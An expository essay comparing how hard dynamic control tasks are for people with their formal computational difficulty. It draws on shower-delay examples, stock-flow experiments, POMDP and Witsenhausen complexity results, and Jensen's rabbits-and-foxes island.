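# Why some simple systems are hard for people to control and some formally hard problems are easy

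## Controlling a system, and two senses of difficulty

In *Does system dynamics or control theory help you to strike a balance?* (2008), Jensen asked students to keep simulated populations of rabbits and foxes on an island steady. Two short equations describe the system completely, yet about half the students failed, whatever their training. In the travelling salesperson problem, people look for the shortest round trip through a set of points on a map. No known computer method solves this problem quickly in every case, but people find routes within 10% of the shortest length for as many as 120 points, and the time they take grows only in proportion to the number of points, according to UC Irvine's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem* (2025).

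Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how well people control simulated systems like the island, and engineers have studied control for much longer. They have gathered a good deal of evidence about which systems people can control, and it doesn't match well with what mathematicians count as hard. Explaining the mismatch requires defining some terms, because "control" and "hard" each have several meanings.

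### A shower with a slow boiler

Control engineering courses often begin with the example of a shower. The *system* is the thing whose behaviour someone wants to influence, here a boiler, some pipe and a mixing knob. Its *state* is everything about it now that affects what it will do next, including the temperature in the boiler and along the whole length of the pipe. The bather feels only the water at the shower head. Turning the knob is the *control action*, and the *goal* is a comfortable temperature, say 38°C.

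FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the online companion to a textbook on feedback systems, defines *feedback* as a connection between two or more changing systems in which each influences the other. The bather, for example, feels the water, turns the knob, and then feels how the water has changed. The term therefore covers both the information a person gets about the results of their actions and the effect of a system's present state on its later state, as when more rabbits this year mean more rabbit births next year.

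A bather can set the shower knob to a position that worked before and wait, without using feedback. Engineers call this open-loop control. Lessard's course notes on control, *Introduction*, list ways it goes wrong: someone else has just showered and the pipes are already warm, the mains water is colder in winter, a toilet flushes, or the bather is in a different building. A bather who feels the water by hand and adjusts the knob doesn't need to know any of this. Peet's lecture slides, *Control Systems*, describe the whole procedure in four lines. The bather turns the knob one way if the water is too cold, the other way if it is too hot, and faster if it is much too cold or much too hot. Peet adds that a bather who goes too fast will overshoot.

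The overshoot comes from delay. Brehmer and Elg (2005), in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, distinguish three kinds, and a bad shower can have all of them:

- *Dead time* is the interval between a decision and the moment when the system begins to respond. The bather turns the knob, and nothing changes at the shower head until the new mixture has travelled down the pipe.
- The *time constant* is the time the decision needs to take effect once the response has begun. The water warms gradually, because the boiler has to heat up and so do the pipes. (Engineers use the term more narrowly, for the time in which about 63% of a change is complete.)
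- *Information delay* is the interval between an effect and the moment when the controller learns of it. A hand in the stream has almost none. Someone who adjusts the boiler in the basement and waits for a shout from upstairs has plenty.

Brehmer and Elg point out that these delays all look the same to the controller, who acts and learns the result only some time later. Telling them apart takes extra knowledge of the system, and it matters because the remedies differ. If the slowness comes from a time constant, the bather can save time by turning the knob to full heat and backing off before the water gets too hot. If it comes from dead time, no setting of the knob will bring the first warm water sooner. A quicker messenger shortens an information delay but doesn't affect the other two. Brehmer and Elg's own example is a fire chief, who has to send as many crews as the fire will need when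 they arrive, not as many as would be enough at the time of the call.

How much harm a delay does depends on how strongly the person reacts. Budd (2021), in *The shower equation*, writes the case of pure dead time as

dT/dt = −k · T(t − d)

where T is the gap between the actual and the desired temperature, d is the delay, and k is the strength of the correction, that is, how fast the bather changes the temperature for each degree of error felt. With no delay the gap simply shrinks, however large k is. With a delay, everything turns on the product of k and d. Below 1/e (about 0.37) the water settles without any swings. Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57) it swings but still settles. Above π/2 the swings grow. So with a delay of ten seconds, a bather who meets a ten-degree error by changing the temperature at more than about 1.6 degrees a second will never get comfortable, and with a delay of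 two seconds the same bather could react almost five times as strongly and still be fine.

### Stocks, microworlds and rules of thumb

If the bather runs a bath instead, the water in the tub is a *stock*, a quantity that accumulates. The tap and the drain are *flows*, the rates at which the stock fills and empties. The stock rises whenever the inflow exceeds the outflow, even while someone is turning the tap down. Rabbits on an island are also a stock, with births as the inflow and deaths as the outflow. So are a firm's inventory and the money in an account.

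Experimenters usually use a *microworld*, a computer simulation of a changing situation that a participant tries to control. In O'Reilly's *World of Showers*, for example, the player controls the tap of a simulated shower. *Approaches to Cognitive Modeling in Dynamic Systems Control* (Holt and Osman, 2017) describes the purpose as keeping mentally demanding features, such as limited information, late feedback and time pressure, within a plausible story about running a company or fighting a forest fire.

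Microworlds vary widely. Funke (2001), in *Dynamic systems as tools for analysing human judgement*, reports that participants can usually manipulate between 2 and 20 variables, while one simulated town had more than 2,000 variables in all. Funke regards this variation as a weakness of the field. When two experiments disagree, it is often unclear whether the cause is what the experimenters changed on purpose or a quirk of the simulated world they chose. Time pressure also differs. In Brehmer's fire-fighting tasks, the fire spreads while the participant is deciding what to do, whereas Jensen's participants decided when the next year on the island should begin.

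A *heuristic* is a simple rule that usually gives an acceptable result without computing the best one. Peet's four lines for the shower are a heuristic. They take little effort, require no model of the boiler, and work in most showers.

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon developed the theory behind the idea of an acceptable result. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he set out to replace the textbook "economic man", who knows the options and can calculate which is best. Simon's alternative was a person who *satisfices*. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) break this into an aspiration level, which is the least the person will accept, and a search that continues until some option reaches it. If nothing does, the person may lower the level. A bather who stops at 37°C instead of hunting for 38°C is satisficing. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978)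 noted that one can also satisfice by finding the exact best answer to a simplified version of the problem, and that neither approach is better in general.

### Formal difficulty and human difficulty

*Formal difficulty* is how hard a problem is by a mathematical measure, such as the computing time it needs in the worst case, or whether anyone can write down a rule for controlling it. The island is easy by these measures because school algebra gives the numbers of rabbits and foxes that keep it in balance. The round trip is hard, and belongs to the class of problems called NP-hard.

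Formal difficulty is a property of a problem as written down, which is not quite the same as the situation a person faces. In an example from Simon's lecture, a factory with fluctuating orders has to decide how much to produce and how much to keep in store. The computation is formidable in general, but Simon and three colleagues made it easy by assuming that every cost rises with the square of a quantity. The best decision then follows from a simple linear formula, and the planner needs only the average forecast of sales, not the full range of possibilities. The assumption simplified only the written problem, and Simon said the formula was at best satisfactory for the actual factory.

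*Human difficulty* is how hard a problem is for people, measured by their errors, their time, their costs or their success rate. The choice of measure can change how hard a problem appears. Jensen's participants either passed or failed, whereas researchers who study the round trip usually score a tour by how much longer it is than the best one. Dry, Lee and colleagues, in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* (2006), found that this excess levelled off at about 11% on large maps. If they had counted only perfect tours as successes, people would presumably have failed on most of those maps. Some of the contrast between the island and the round trip therefore comes from the scoring. Scoring probably doesn't explain all of it, because about half of Jensen's participants failed even though the number of rabbits only had to come close to its balancing value.

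A controller may have trouble finding out how the system works, computing the right action, or carrying it out in time. Funke separates the first task (system identification) from steering towards a goal (system control), which includes the other two. Experimenters often test identification and control one after the other. Someone balancing a stick on a fingertip knows which way to move, but drops the stick by moving too late.

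These parts do not always go together. Holt and Osman describe a simulated sugar factory that most participants controlled better than chance, even though they could not say how it worked. Participants on Jensen's island were in nearly the opposite position. They had a complete written description and no time pressure, so in principle they only had to draw the right conclusions from four sentences. Outside the laboratory, learning and control are harder to separate, since a bather who nudges the knob is both learning about the shower and trying to get warm. Funke concedes that the line between exploring and controlling may be "more apparent than real".

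Still, the division suggests one reason why the two kinds of difficulty diverge. Computing time measures only the computing part. People can fail at a problem that takes very little computing time because they misunderstand the system, or because they understand it but act too late.

### Three views of why people fail or succeed

John Sterman, who studies management and system dynamics at MIT, holds that people misperceive feedback. They overlook delays and accumulations, and so act as if each decision had its whole effect at once. Sterman built this into a model of managers ordering goods in a supply chain. As Holt and Osman summarise it, the simulated manager starts from expected sales, corrects for the stock on hand and ignores the delays, which produces the same swings between glut and shortage seen with human players. Cronin and Gonzalez, in *Understanding the building blocks of dynamic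 systems* (2007), reached a similar conclusion about stocks and flows, calling the misperception "pervasive" and reporting that neither a familiar setting nor stronger motivation helped. If Sterman is right, people should have difficulty almost wherever there is delay and accumulation, and most people, including engineers, should overshoot when adjusting a shower that responds slowly.

The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer and the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer emphasize heuristics and how well they fit the situations in which people live. Brehmer and Elg accept the laboratory evidence that people show an "obvious lack of understanding of dynamics", but they observe that people have run some dynamic systems successfully for centuries. To explain this, they hypothesize that people cope with delays by using rules that do not require them to understand the delays. Many American cities,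 for instance, require fire stations to be located where crews can reach any burning house within a set time, so that all fires can get much the same response.

Gigerenzer argues more broadly that we should judge a strategy by how well it does in its environment compared with the other strategies available there, measured by profit or accurate predictions. Artinger and colleagues call this ecological rationality. They accept that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing where people know all the options and the odds, but argue that it can do better where nobody can know them or compute the best choice. On this account, a bather should manage the shower well at home but go wrong in a hotel where the delay is different.

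Peter Bossaerts and Carsten Murawski argue that formal difficulty does predict human difficulty if it is measured for the particular case a person faces. A label such as NP-hard describes the worst cases of a whole class of problems, and many *instances* in the class (particular cases, such as one map of 20 points) are easier. In *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (2018), they reason that people, like computers, have limited time and memory, so their ability to solve instances should fall as the computing requirements rise. They had already applied this idea in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (2016) to the puzzle of packing the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit.

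*Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* (Franco, Doroc and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to measure how hard an instance of a problem is. It turns the round trip into a yes-or-no question: is there a tour no longer than a given length? The closer that length is to the shortest possible tour, the harder the instance counts, and lengths far above or below it count as easy. The study measures human performance by how often people answer correctly and how long they take. All of this work uses puzzles that stay fixed while the person thinks, so it cannot yet predict performance for the bather, whose water keeps changing.

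## Theory: what mathematics counts as a hard control problem

Mathematicians measure the formal difficulty of a control problem in two main ways. Control theorists ask whether some rule will keep the system steady, or do so optimally, and whether anyone can write that rule down. Computer scientists ask how the computing time grows as the problem gets bigger. A problem can be hard by one measure and easy by the other, and neither was designed to measure how hard a problem is for people.

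Computer scientists sort problems into classes. The class P contains the problems that a program can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes far longer. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP. PSPACE, which includes all of NP, contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. A problem is *undecidable* if no program gives the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time and memory.

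Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, so calling an NP-hard problem hard assumes that they do. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in that assumption at 96% in a post of 24 November, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

### A problem with a one-line answer

Suppose the bather from the shower example can adjust the water once every few seconds. Let x be the gap in degrees between the actual and the desired temperature, and u the correction. If there is no delay, the gap at the next step is

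x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

This system is *linear*, meaning that doubling both the gap and the correction doubles the result. If discomfort rises with the square of the gap, and the bother of turning the knob rises with the square of the correction, the bather wants to minimize the total of x² + u² over all future steps. This is the same kind of *quadratic* cost that made Simon's factory problem easy.

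Doubling the gap and every correction would quadruple every cost, so the lowest possible total, starting from a gap of x, must be P·x² for some number P. At each step the bather has to choose the u that minimises

x² + u² + P·(x + u)²

where the last term is the cost of everything that happens later. Calculus gives u = −x·P/(1 + P). Putting this back into the expression gives a total of x²·(1 + P/(1 + P)), which has to equal P·x². So P² = P + 1, P is about 1.618, and

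u = −0.618·x

The bather does best by removing about 62% of the remaining gap at each step. Starting from ten degrees, this gives a total cost of about 162, compared with about 167 for removing half the gap each time. Any fraction between 40% and 90% gives a total cost at most 13% above the minimum, so a bather who doesn't know the equations can do nearly as well with a rough rule such as halving the gap.

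The same approach works for much larger systems. With many variables, the single multiplier becomes a table of multipliers, which standard methods compute in time that grows roughly as the cube of the number of variables. Random disturbances that average out to zero leave the table unchanged. If the readings are also noisy, and all the noise follows a bell curve, the controller applies the same multipliers to its best estimate of the state.

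Dead time barely changes the mathematics either. If each correction arrives two steps later than before, the best rule is still to remove 62% of a gap, but now the gap that will remain once the corrections already in the pipe have arrived. To calculate that gap, the bather only has to add two numbers to the present one. A bather who instead removes 62% of the present gap will never get comfortable, because the water will keep swinging about 11 degrees either side of the target.

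### Planning with a hidden state

In a *Markov decision process*, the controller always knows which of a list of states the system is in. The present state and the chosen action alone determine the probability of each possible next state. A program can find the best plan by working backwards from the last step. At each step, it tries every action in every state and averages over the states that might follow. With K states, K actions and K steps, this takes about K⁴ operations (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*), so doubling K multiplies the work by about 16.

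Control problems get much harder when the controller cannot see the state. Dobson and colleagues mention the example of a parent who is deciding when to feed a baby and has to guess whether it is hungry from its mood and the time since the last feed. If the parent can feed or wait, and the baby can cry or be quiet, each step has four possible combinations. Ten steps have more than a million possible histories, and a complete plan gives an action for every one of them.

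The parent can replace the history with a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible state, without losing anything. For a baby that is either hungry or not, the belief is a single number. For a system with many states, it is a long list of numbers, and the number of beliefs a program has to consider can grow exponentially with the length of the list.

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that the hidden-state problem is among the hardest in PSPACE, while the visible-state version is in P. It also showed that many processors working in parallel probably can't solve the visible-state version very much faster, unless the system is deterministic. This might matter for brains, whose neurons are slow but work in parallel.

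Finding the best plan is still hard even if we consider only simpler plans, which react to nothing but the latest observation. Dobson and colleagues cite a proof that this problem is NP-hard. A rule of this kind, such as "feed when it cries", is easy to follow, but finding the best one may take a very long time.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis assumed a fixed number of steps. In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that without such a limit the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can always determine whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. But if later rewards count for less and less, a program can approximate the best achievable value to any desired accuracy by ignoring everything after a distant enough step.

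Both results still hold. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) extends them to controllers who care about risk as well as the average outcome, and again finds that problems are PSPACE-hard with a fixed number of steps and undecidable without one. Recent progress has come from identifying easier cases. Dobson and colleagues consider systems in which the controller can guess the true state from the latest observation alone and be right with at least some fixed probability, whatever that state is. If the probability is one half, at least one of the last seven guesses is correct more than 99% of the time. The planner doesn't know which guess was correct, but it can keep track of the odds, which summarize the past briefly enough to plan with. The computing time then grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than exponentially.

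An earlier proof that no method could do much better than this relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about making a list of short conditions true all at once, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis in October, so a faster planning method may exist.

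### Two controllers who cannot talk

In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a two-step problem that looks almost as easy as the shower. Its dynamics are linear, its costs are quadratic and its noise follows a bell curve. It is difficult because two controllers act in turn and the second doesn't know what the first one saw.

Imagine one person at the boiler in the basement and another at the knob upstairs. The one in the basement has a perfect thermometer but pays for every correction. The one upstairs can turn the knob for free, but has a thermometer that is typically off by a degree. They can agree on rules beforehand and cannot talk afterwards. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, write the cost as

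k²·(first correction)² + (final gap)²

averaged over many attempts. In Witsenhausen's own example, the starting gap is typically 5 degrees and k is 0.2.

If both people correct in proportion to what they read, their lowest possible cost is about 0.96. Suppose the person in the basement instead always moves the water to exactly 5 degrees too hot or 5 degrees too cold, whichever is nearer. Even with a bad thermometer, the person upstairs can nearly always tell which of the two it is, and turns the knob by 5 degrees to correct it. The cost falls to about 0.40 because the first correction also signals the water's temperature to the person upstairs, which proportional corrections do much less effectively.

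For decades nobody could write down the best pair of rules. In October 2026, Lu and Li proved exactly when proportional rules are best. They are always best if the starting gap is typically half a degree or less. With a typical gap of 5 degrees, they are best only if k is at least about 1.98, nearly ten times its value in Witsenhausen's example. Lu and Li also showed that when proportional rules are not best, the basement's best rule is not "tame". Tame functions include everything one can build from polynomials, roots, exponentials and logarithms, so no formula of that kind gives the best rule. As the starting gap grows, the ratio of the corrected gap to the starting gap keeps fluctuating without settling.

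By the control theorist's measure, the problem now looks harder than it did when people had only failed to find a formula. However, the proof concerns the exact optimum and does not imply that simple rules do badly. Lu and Li cite earlier work by Grover, Park and Sahai, who found strategies whose cost stays within a constant factor of the best possible, whatever the values of k and the starting gap. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025) also approximated the best rules numerically in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*.

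Larger problems of this type are also computationally hard. When several controllers each see only part of the system's state, planning for them takes more than polynomial time in the worst case, whether or not P equals NP.

### Why the ranking need not carry over to people

A complexity class describes how a problem's hardest instances behave as they grow without limit, so Bossaerts and Murawski look at single instances instead. They use the knapsack puzzle, a packing problem that is also NP-hard. In its yes-or-no form, the question is whether some set of items is worth at least a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Take four items with weights 2, 5, 8 and 4 and values 3, 2, 6 and 9. No set is worth at least 15 within a weight limit of 10, but several are worth at least 12 within a limit of 12.

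In *Phase transition in the knapsack problem*, Yadav, Sardina and colleagues (2018) generated random puzzles with up to 50 items and gave them to two standard computer programs. The programs quickly solved puzzles with a generous weight limit and a low value target, and those with a tight limit and a high target. The slow puzzles lay in between, where the chance that a solution exists drops sharply from near one to near zero. For 50 items, the slowest had a limit between 40% and 52% of the items' total weight and a target between 52% and 68% of their total value. People also took longest on puzzles near this boundary.

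Practitioners have long known that many instances of formally hard problems are manageable. According to *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, existing tools can often solve or closely approximate practical cases of NP-complete problems (NP-hard problems that are also in NP), including the travelling salesperson problem. The post recommends treating NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches.

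The way a problem's difficulty grows as its size increases without limit can also be misleading about problems of ordinary size. OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption of complexity theory, at about the same time as Anthropic. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a puzzle that large, so the refutation makes no difference to any puzzle that a person or a machine will ever face.

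Many hardness results also apply only to exact answers. For any percentage above zero, some polynomial-time method is guaranteed to find a round trip through points on a flat map that is within that percentage of the shortest. The knapsack puzzle has the same property. So people's ability to draw nearly shortest round trips does not contradict complexity theory.

Other problems stay hard even when an approximate solution is enough, such as a pretty good chip design instead of a perfect one (Simons Foundation, *Approximately Hard*). One such problem is dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A known method always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard, and it implies similar limits for many other problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson,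 2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The results that depended on the conjecture therefore now hold if P differs from NP.

Planning with a hidden state is also hard to approximate. Lusena and colleagues (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, showed that for several versions of the problem, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a plan within a constant factor of the best, unless complexity classes that most experts believe to be different are the same. This result only rules out guarantees that cover every case, though. A parent can feed a baby well on most days without a method guaranteed to work for every conceivable baby.

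Worst cases and exact answers make problems look harder than they usually are in practice. The formal measures also leave out some things that can make an easy problem hard for a person, and one of these is ignorance of the system. In all the planning problems above, the planner knows every probability and every reward in advance. The participants in many microworld experiments know much less. Funke gives an example with two inputs, A and B, and two outputs, Y and Z:

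Y(t+1) = 2·A(t)

Z(t+1) = 3·A(t) − 2·B(t) + 0.5·Y(t) + 0.9·Z(t)

Anyone who has these equations can bring both outputs to their targets in one step by choosing A to set Y and then B to set Z. The participants see only the variables and their past values, so they have to identify the system first. Even someone who knew the system was linear would need several well-chosen trials to find the weights.

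The formal measures also ignore how a problem is presented. Complexity theorists treat two descriptions as equivalent if a program can quickly convert one into the other. A map of 20 points and a table of the 190 distances between them therefore have the same formal difficulty, but few people would want to plan a round trip from the table. Changing the labels on the variables doesn't change the equations either, but Funke notes that the labels strongly affect how well people do.

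### Limits on what a mind can compute

Mathematics alone can still establish some facts about people. It gives the best possible score. In the shower example, no bather can get the total cost below about 162, so an experimenter who measures 200 knows that the bather could have lowered it by at most about 38. Mathematics can also show that a good simple rule exists, as it does for the shower and for the two people in the basement and upstairs. Experiments are needed to show whether people find and use the rule.

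In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij made the more ambitious argument that psychologists should look for theories in which the mind's tasks are *tractable*, or feasible to compute with realistic resources. Like Bossaerts and Murawski, van Rooij started from the limits on a mind's time and memory. If a problem takes exponential time to solve exactly, a theory that people solve it exactly can be right only for small instances.

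Van Rooij thought that restricting theories to polynomial time would exclude too much. For some problems, computing time grows very rapidly with only one feature of the input, and that feature may stay small in everyday life. If a task takes 2^k × n operations, where n is the number of objects in a scene and k is the number that conflict with one another, a scene with 1,000 objects and 5 conflicts takes 32,000 operations. With 50 conflicts, it takes more than a quintillion. A theory that uses such a method is plausible as long as it also explains why people rarely meet many conflicts at once.

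One objection is that the thesis constrains theories of the mind much more than it predicts what people will do. Balancing Jensen's island, for example, is tractable by any standard, and many participants still failed. For the round trip, the thesis implies only that people don't find the exact shortest tour on every large map, which is equally compatible with tours 2% or 60% too long. Predicting performance also requires a claim about which method people use or, as Bossaerts and Murawski provide, a measure of how hard each instance is.

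The objection seems right, but ruling out theories is useful in a field where it is easy to assume that people behave optimally. Suppose a psychologist proposes that fire chiefs choose the best possible plan given everything they have seen so far. This requires planning with a hidden state, which is too hard for the proposal to be true of fires in general. Saying that chiefs only approximate the best plan doesn't solve the problem, because guaranteed approximation is hard too. The psychologist would have to explain why the fires chiefs actually face are easier than the worst case, or describe a simpler rule that chiefs follow and accept that it will sometimes fail.

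## Experiments on accumulation and balance

In the least demanding experiments on dynamic systems, participants control nothing and only have to work out how a stock changes, given the flows into and out of it. In 2000, Linda Booth Sweeney and John Sterman showed graduate students at MIT a picture of a bathtub with graphs of the water running in and draining out, and asked them to sketch how much water was in the tub over time. The task had no delays or feedback, and the flows followed simple patterns. *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008) reports that fewer than half the students sketched the amount of water correctly.

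A later version replaces the tub with a department store. A line graph shows how many people enter and leave each minute for 30 minutes. Participants answer four questions about when the most people entered, when the most left, when the most were in the store, and when the fewest were. Cronin and colleagues gave the task to 173 students on a graduate course at MIT, all of whom had taken calculus. Nearly all answered the first two questions correctly (96% and 95%), but only 44% answered the third correctly and 31% the fourth.

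The last two questions require no arithmetic. More people enter than leave until minute 13, and after that more leave than enter, so the store is fullest at minute 13. It must be emptiest at the start or the end. The area between the two lines is larger after minute 13 than before it, so the store loses more people than it gained and is emptiest at the end.

The same researchers later used a shorter version of the task, which is small enough to show in full. The last two rows give the answer that participants had to work out.

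| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering | 9 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Leaving | 8 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 12 |
| Change | +1 | +5 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +2 | 0 | −2 | −9 | −4 | −5 | −4 |
| Inside, compared with the start | +1 | +6 | +7 | +9 | +10 | +12 | +12 | +10 | +1 | −3 | −8 | −12 |

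The store is fullest in minutes 6 and 7. The most tempting wrong answer is minute 2, when the number of people inside rises fastest. In the 30-minute version, 29% of the students made the equivalent mistake, and 30% said the store was emptiest when it was losing people fastest.

Cronin and colleagues call these errors *stock-flow failure*, and trace most of them to the *correlation heuristic*, the assumption that a stock moves as its inflow or net inflow does. To test this, they asked another 282 students to draw the number of people in the store for one of eight pairs of flows. Overall, 54% drew the right shape. The figure was 83% when both flows were constant and 19% when the inflow followed an S-shaped curve. Of the wrong drawings, 71% copied the shape of the inflow or net inflow, occasionally upside down. In one case, the inflow started equal to a constant outflow and then rose steadily.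 The number of people inside should curve upwards, because each minute adds more people than the last, but 89% of the students who drew it wrong drew a straight line.

The heuristic works when the net inflow grows by a fixed percentage each year, because the stock ends up growing in the same way. This may be why it seems reasonable to people who follow economic statistics, many of which grow roughly exponentially. The heuristic fails when the trend changes. A government that halves its deficit is still adding to its debt, and a country that cuts its carbon dioxide emissions may still be adding to the amount in the air.

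### Changing the format, the incentive and the feedback

Cronin and colleagues tested several explanations for the students' wrong answers, such as that they found the graph confusing or didn't try hard enough. They gave 271 students the 12-minute version as a line graph, a bar chart, a table or a paragraph of text. When asked when the store was fullest, 52% answered correctly with the line graph, 69% with the bar chart, 54% with the table and 47% with the text. The researchers concluded that format made little difference, since none of the differences they tested on the two stock questions was statistically significant. But they compared the original 30-minute graph only with the shorter line graph. The gap between the original graph (44%) and the shorter bar chart (69%) is unlikely to be due to chance, although the two groups took the course in different years.

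A more familiar story didn't clearly help either. Among 47 students at Carnegie Mellon, 22% found the maximum when the graph described a store, 23% when it described a bathtub, and 38% when it described the distance between two cars. With 13 to 18 students in each group, only a very large effect would have shown up.

To test motivation, the researchers told 32 undergraduates at George Mason University that they could leave as soon as they got all four answers right, but would otherwise have to stay for up to an hour. On the first attempt, 16% found the minute when the store was fullest, compared with 19% of students without this incentive. The researchers then told the 32 which answers were wrong and let them try again. After two attempts 28% had found the right minute, after six 81% had, and the rest never did. Commenting on an earlier report of this experiment, Jensen points out that nobody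 can tell whether the students who eventually succeeded had understood the problem or had simply tried one interesting-looking minute after another.

In an even easier exercise, ten people enter an empty store every minute and five leave, and participants write down how many are in the store in each of five minutes. The answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Of 37 undergraduates, 18 got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5 every time. Misreading the question probably doesn't explain most of the errors, because none of the 18 could then say when the store in a second graph was fullest, whereas about half of the others could. Some of the 18 may still have thought the question was about the change in each minute.

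### Is it the graph?

Critics argue that the tasks measure how people cope with a particular kind of diagram. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design* reports an experiment with 277 people aged 18 to 75, from varied educational and professional backgrounds. About 80% solved stock-and-flow problems presented only in words. Small changes to the task, such as giving the initial stock, also reduced errors considerably. *Does Modification of Representation Format Affect Stock–Flow Thinking?* reports that drawing each flow as the amount that arrives or leaves in one unit of time also helped.

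The point about the initial stock fits the original results. The department-store graph doesn't show how many people were inside at the start, and 17% of the MIT students said it was impossible to determine when the store was fullest. They were wrong, because the starting number affects how many people are inside but not when the number peaks. The mistake is understandable, though, and it is different from using the correlation heuristic.

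Cronin and colleagues can reply that almost all the students read the graph correctly when the question was about a flow. They also asked 12 MIT support staff to judge by eye which of the two areas was larger, and all 12 chose correctly. Their text version produced no better results than the graphs. But that version listed 24 numbers in sentences, which may have been harder to use than the verbal problems that 80% of people solved. Reading the highest point of one line, as the flow question required, is also much easier than combining two lines correctly.

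These experiments show that many educated people fail to apply the concept of accumulation to a graph of flows. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* replicated this result with 400 participants. The critics seem to be right that the experiments don't show that people lack the concept itself, since few people believe that a bath will empty while the tap runs faster than the drain. But the failure matters in practice, because budgets, emissions and hospital admissions often reach decision-makers as graphs of flows.

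Teaching helps people solve accumulation problems on paper. In *Does correlation heuristic dependence reduce due to classroom teaching?*, Choudhary, Rao and Dutt (2023) describe a course at an Indian institute of technology that admitted 45 of its 90 applicants at random. The other 45 served as a comparison group. At the start, no more than a fifth of either group knew when the department store was fullest. The course took 42 hours over five months, and both groups drew four stocks halfway through and four more at the end. The students on the course drew 64% of them correctly, and the others drew 27% correctly. Because admission was random, this is good evidence that the course caused the difference. It doesn't show that the students became better at controlling anything, because they were tested on paper problems much like the ones the course prepared them for.

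In *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure*, Strohhecker examined whether scores on such tests predict how well people control a system. Students at a German business school ran a simulated pump factory for 26 weeks, a task similar to the beer game, a supply-chain exercise, but simpler. They then took five paper tests of accumulation and averaged 49%. Students with higher scores tended to have lower factory costs, but the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in costs. After Strohhecker allowed for intelligence and for marks in economics and business courses, the remaining link was weak enough to be due to chance. However, the analysis covered only 63 students and the three measures were correlated, so the test may matter more than this result suggests.

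The factory results were also poor compared with what simple rules would have achieved. A manager who each week started producing as many pumps as customers had just ordered would have run up costs of €146,905, and 33 of the 72 students did worse than that. Even a manager who ordered 1,000 pumps a week until week 22 and then stopped would have beaten 27 of them. These rules worked tolerably well, and many students did worse by adjusting production more actively or by consistently producing too little.

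### Rabbits and foxes

Jensen's island combines accumulation with feedback. It has two stocks, and the size of each affects the flows of the other. The participant can't add or remove rabbits, but can set the number of foxes once a year. The aim is to reach a state in which both populations stay constant without further help. Four sentences describe the system completely:

1. Each rabbit has two offspring a year.
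2. Each fox eats 4% of the rabbits a year.
3. One fox is born for every 180 rabbits eaten.
4. A fifth of the foxes die each year.

With R for the number of rabbits and F for the number of foxes, these become two equations for the yearly rates of change:

dR/dt = 2·R − 0.04·R·F

dF/dt = 0.04·R·F/180 − 0.2·F

The rabbits are in balance when births equal deaths, so 2·R = 0.04·R·F. The number of rabbits cancels out, leaving F = 2/0.04 = 50. The foxes are in balance when 0.04·R·F/180 = 0.2·F. The number of foxes cancels out, leaving R = 0.2 × 180/0.04 = 900.

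The answer is odd, which probably makes the task harder. The right number of foxes depends on how fast rabbits breed, and the right number of rabbits depends on how fast foxes die. Having the right ratio of rabbits to foxes is not enough to keep the populations steady. There are 18 rabbits per fox at the balance point, but 720 rabbits and 40 foxes have the same ratio, and there the rabbits are increasing at 40% a year. A person might still reasonably look for the right ratio, and several of Jensen's engineering students did look for a single relation of some kind.

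The game starts with 500 rabbits and 40 foxes. If the participant does nothing, the populations swing. To see how fast, let r be the number of rabbits above 900 and f the number of foxes above 50. Near the balance point the equations simplify to

dr/dt ≈ −36·f

df/dt ≈ r/90

Extra foxes make the rabbits decline, and extra rabbits make the foxes increase. Together the equations give d²r/dt² ≈ −0.4·r, which is the equation of a pendulum. One swing takes 2π/√0.4, or about 9.9 years, so a 30-year game covers about three. From the starting point, the equations predict that the rabbits rise to about 1,900 and fall to about 330. The island doesn't settle if the player waits, and in the actual program the swings grow slightly because it calculates in monthly steps.

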